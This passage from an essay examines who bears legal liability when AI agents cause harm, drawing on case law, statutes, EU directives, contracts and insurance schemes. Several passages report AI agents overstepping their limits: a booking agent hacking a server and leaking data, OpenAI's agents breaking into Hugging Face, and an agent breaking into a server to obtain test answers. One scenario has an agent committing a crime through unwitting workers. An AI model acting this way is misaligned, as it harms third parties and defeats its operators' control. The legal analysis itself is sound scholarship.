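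The tribunal decided the case under ordinary negligence rules. It found that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused Moffatt a loss when he relied on it. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, according to the lawyer Kirsten Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* offers limited guidance, though lawyers often cite it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. It was also an easy case, because the chatbot made a false statement about the airline's prices on the airline's own website, and nobody had to work out which of several companies was responsible.

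Under California's AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't defend a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The legislature's analysis notes that nobody had yet tried this defence in court, but supporters wanted to settle the question in advance because litigation is slow. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

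TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability by ruling out arguments about what a company could have foreseen. But the final text, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

This answers TechNet, but it also lets a defendant make much the same excuse. Company B could not tell a Californian court that its agents had emptied the district by themselves, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that they would, which is Matthias's argument about learning machines. Courts would have to decide how to distinguish the permitted defence from the forbidden one.

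According to The Business Times, a defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, a view Lauwaert and Oimann share. This test can be hard to apply to AI agents. In one example, a woman asks her agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have checked with her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. A company that sold booking agents would foresee some wrong bookings, but perhaps not a cyberattack.

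The example comes from a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May 2026. More than 20 lawyers from government, universities and private practice contributed to the 36-page paper, according to PPC Land's *Singapore maps who is liable when AI agents cause harm* (2026). IMDA (2026) asks who should bear the loss when an AI agent does something unexpected despite safeguards. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*, the paper doesn't cover criminal law or recommend specific policies.

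The harms a company can foresee also change over time. In May, a developer might have persuaded a court that nobody expects an agent to hack a server to finish an ordinary task. That claim would be much harder to believe after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

### An act nobody intended

American computer-crime law requires more than foreseeability. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Suppose a company tells an agent to do well in a test, and the agent breaks into another company's server to find the answers. The first company meant to run the agent but may not have meant it to enter the server. Prosecutors could prove intent more easily if staff had seen what the agent was doing and let it carry on.

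Courts have sometimes looked to the programmer's intentions, as in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, where a glitch led a trading program to exchange cryptocurrencies at 250 times the market rate. Looking to intentions was reasonable there because the program always did exactly what its code specified. But the programmer of an AI agent may never have considered the act in question.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes how an AI agent could commit a crime without anyone having a guilty mind. A user asks for something lawful. The agent decides that a crime is the best way to get it, and hires people through an online jobs platform to run errands that each look harmless. The user and the workers don't know about the crime, and current law doesn't treat software as having a mind.

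Krook supports this with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in December 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. A person who had encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts require very little encouragement for someone to count as one. Chail himself was plainly responsible, though, so the case shows the lack of an accomplice to hold responsible more than a crime for which no one was responsible.

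Krook proposes new offences based on recklessness, and strict liability for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge. This would make prosecutions easier, but it seems harsh on a hired worker who only delivered a parcel.

The first major appeal ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. When a user sends it to Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued when Perplexity did not. A district court issued a temporary ban, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it.

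In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, reasoned that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, the court resolved any ambiguity against liability. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution as accomplices.

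The ruling does not settle what happens when an agent does something nobody planned. Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, so the court didn't have to ask who intended the visit. The court decided only that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. It did not rule on the Act's other requirements, or on whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence law.

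In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy welcomes the decision but stresses how narrow it is. Eric Goldman, who published the piece on his blog, adds that a provider might legally count as the one acting if it gave its users enough help, although nobody knows how much that would be.

If OpenAI faced a claim over the attack on Hugging Face, it could not blame a separate user, because it had built the agents and set them to work itself. A court following the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might well conclude that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's computers. A prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI had done so intentionally.

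On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to lower that requirement. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers.

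Recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk, so it is odd to apply the word to an AI agent. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes Hawley's own outline, which is clearer because it applies the word to companies that design agents and users who deploy them. The test for developers is closer to negligence, and Murphy has talked of prison for the heads of AI companies. That is a severe penalty for failing to realise something, although an executive who had followed the news that summer would struggle to argue that they had no reason to know.

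The bill is not law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. The bill also wouldn't help the families in the heatwave case, because the dispatch agents didn't hack anything.

Courts may have to consider similar questions before Congress acts. Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing under California's computer-access law, which also depends on what the defendant knew. Florida's attorney general is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that outsiders have approved.

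### Making harm easier to prove

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

The directive also helps claimants who struggle to get evidence, as the subpostmasters did with Horizon's records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

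The families could use these rules against company B, but only if it had put its software on the market after 9 December 2026. Company B might still escape liability if it could show that no scientific or technical knowledge at the time would have revealed the defect. The directive allows member states to remove this defence, so a family's chances could depend on the country it lived in.

The directive also generally does not cover organisations that only use a product, such as the city. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring claims against them. Once a claimant had shown that an operator was at fault, a court could in some cases have presumed that the fault led to what the AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Negligence claims against operators therefore still depend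 mainly on national law.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes organising such claims under existing legal principles. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his five layers of human choice, which would apply to the ambulance service as follows.

- **Objective:** company B decided what the agents should achieve, such as answering as many requests for vehicles as possible.
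- **Training:** its engineers chose the data and feedback that shaped how the agents traded.
- **Deployment:** the city connected them to other services' agents and gave them permission to lend.
- **Instructions:** officials set the minimum number of ambulances for each district.
- **Care after launch:** somebody had to watch for near misses and respond to them.

For each layer, Hilbert would ask whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility among those involved. An inquiry would then look beyond the afternoon of the shortage, in which Audita, the system for analysing agents' messages, found no broken duty.

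Hilbert acknowledges that several companies may have shaped the same system, that they hold most of the evidence, that systems change after launch, and that lawsuits are slow. He suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show that it took adequate care. His framework works well if somebody made a bad choice. But if the city and company B chose carefully at all five layers, nobody would owe the families anything under it. The families would then need a fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which Hilbert also mentions and which pays without proof of fault.

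Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard draw on medieval English animal law to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them. The table uses examples from Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pet dog: New York City's chatbot for businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
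| **Higher risk** | Dangerous dog: software that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents, with nobody in control |

Treating the ambulance system like a dangerous dog would subject the city and the companies to closer regulation and make them liable for its mistakes. But even when a system has an owner, people might not take that owner to court. New York's chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and no court ever considered who was responsible.

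The Harvard team wants governments to keep wolves away from anything dangerous, and suggests that such agents carry digital tags naming an owner. If nobody can trace an agent to a person, Weinstock would treat it somewhat like a corporation, which raises the same difficulties as other forms of AI personhood. Harvard Magazine describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but the comparison is poor because OpenAI owned and ran those agents, so they were more like dangerous dogs that had got out.

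### Contracts that move the cost

Businesses can agree by contract who will pay for an AI agent's mistakes. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI companies changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Such terms can be fair if the customer chose how to use the agent and could have supervised it. They are less fair when the mistake comes from the model itself, which the customer cannot inspect or change.

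The families signed no contract with company B, so the company's terms with the city could not stop them from suing it. But if the city had promised to reimburse company B for any claims, taxpayers would end up paying. Company B would then have less reason to fix its agents, and the city would have a strong reason to fix them but no access to the code. A city with good lawyers would refuse to make that promise, or ask in return for the right to test the agents and switch them off. A small charity that buys the same software online probably has to accept the terms as written.

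Contracts can also make it harder to see who is responsible. A resident who reads that the city accepts sole responsibility may reasonably conclude that company B did nothing wrong, although the clause reflects only which side had more bargaining power. The European directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to people harmed by a defective product, but it doesn't stop businesses from dividing the cost among themselves afterwards.

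### Payment without blame

A court can make company B pay forty families without finding a single person who deserves blame, so someone who believes in responsibility gaps could accept every rule described so far and still say that a gap remains. But courts have never limited liability to people who deserve blame. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his judgement, and that it was his misfortune not to be more intelligent. The court still held him to the standard of a prudent person. Even if he had done his best, one of the two men had to bear the loss.

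The same is true of the ambulance deaths. If the court orders nobody to pay, the costs stay with the families, who lost a parent's wages or had to pay for a funeral, and who are certainly not to blame. It is fairer to make company B pay, because it profited from the system, and this needs less justification than condemning it would. The families should be compensated even though liability does not close the gap in blame.

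Liability can also prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for shortages has a reason to test its agents in hot weather, even if no one there would feel guilty about a shortage. This works only if the cost falls on people who can change the system. The Australian government paid the Robodebt compensation from public funds, which put little pressure on the officials who had run the scheme.

An apology is harder to get from a court than money. Companies often settle claims without admitting anything, so the families could be paid and never learn what went wrong. Lawyers may also advise a company not to apologise in case it sounds like a confession. Parliament tried to reduce that fear in England and Wales with the Compensation Act 2006, under which an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The head of the ambulance service could therefore apologise with less legal risk, though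 the law cannot ensure that she is sincere.

Blaming someone fairly requires a finding about what they knew and chose. A negligence trial may produce one, since witnesses must explain what tests they ran and why they ignored a warning. Some American courts can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss and express condemnation. These generally require malice or something like recklessness, so they are unavailable when no one did anything very wrong. Strict liability may produce even less information, because the families can win without anyone examining how careful company B was.

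### When the money runs out

Victims can collect only as much compensation as the liable party can pay. Suppose a court awards £1 million for each of the forty deaths and company B has £10 million, including insurance. The families would get a quarter of what they are owed. Company B would go bankrupt, but its shareholders would normally lose no more than they had invested.

This also weakens deterrence, a problem the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose the £40 million disaster has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and a £1.5 million test would prevent it. The test is worth running, because the expected harm is £4 million. But company B can lose only £10 million, so its own expected loss is £1 million, and it would save money by skipping the test.

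One remedy is to let victims collect the whole amount from any liable party. American law on cleaning up hazardous waste works this way when nobody can divide the harm, and Hilbert sees it as a possible model for AI. The families could then claim £40 million from the city, which would have to recover what it could from company B. The families would be paid in full, but a city that had made a small mistake might have to pay for a bankrupt supplier's much larger one.

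Another is compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full £40 million would want to know whether company B had run the test, and could charge more if it had not. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that lawyers at a congressional panel in October 2026 discussed the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents, in relation to harm too large for one insurer. Each nuclear plant carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared pool, up to a limit. Beyond the limit, Congress decides what further help to provide.

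The nuclear scheme gives every operator a financial interest in how safely the others behave. But insurers roughly understand reactors and how they fail, whereas AI systems change every few months. The panellists also warned that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Insurers usually rely on their customers not all having a bad year at once. If ambulance services across Europe used agents built on one model, and a heatwave confused them all in the same week, the claims would arrive together and could bankrupt the insurers too. Governments would then have to decide whether to cover the unpaid claims with public money or leave the families to bear the losses.
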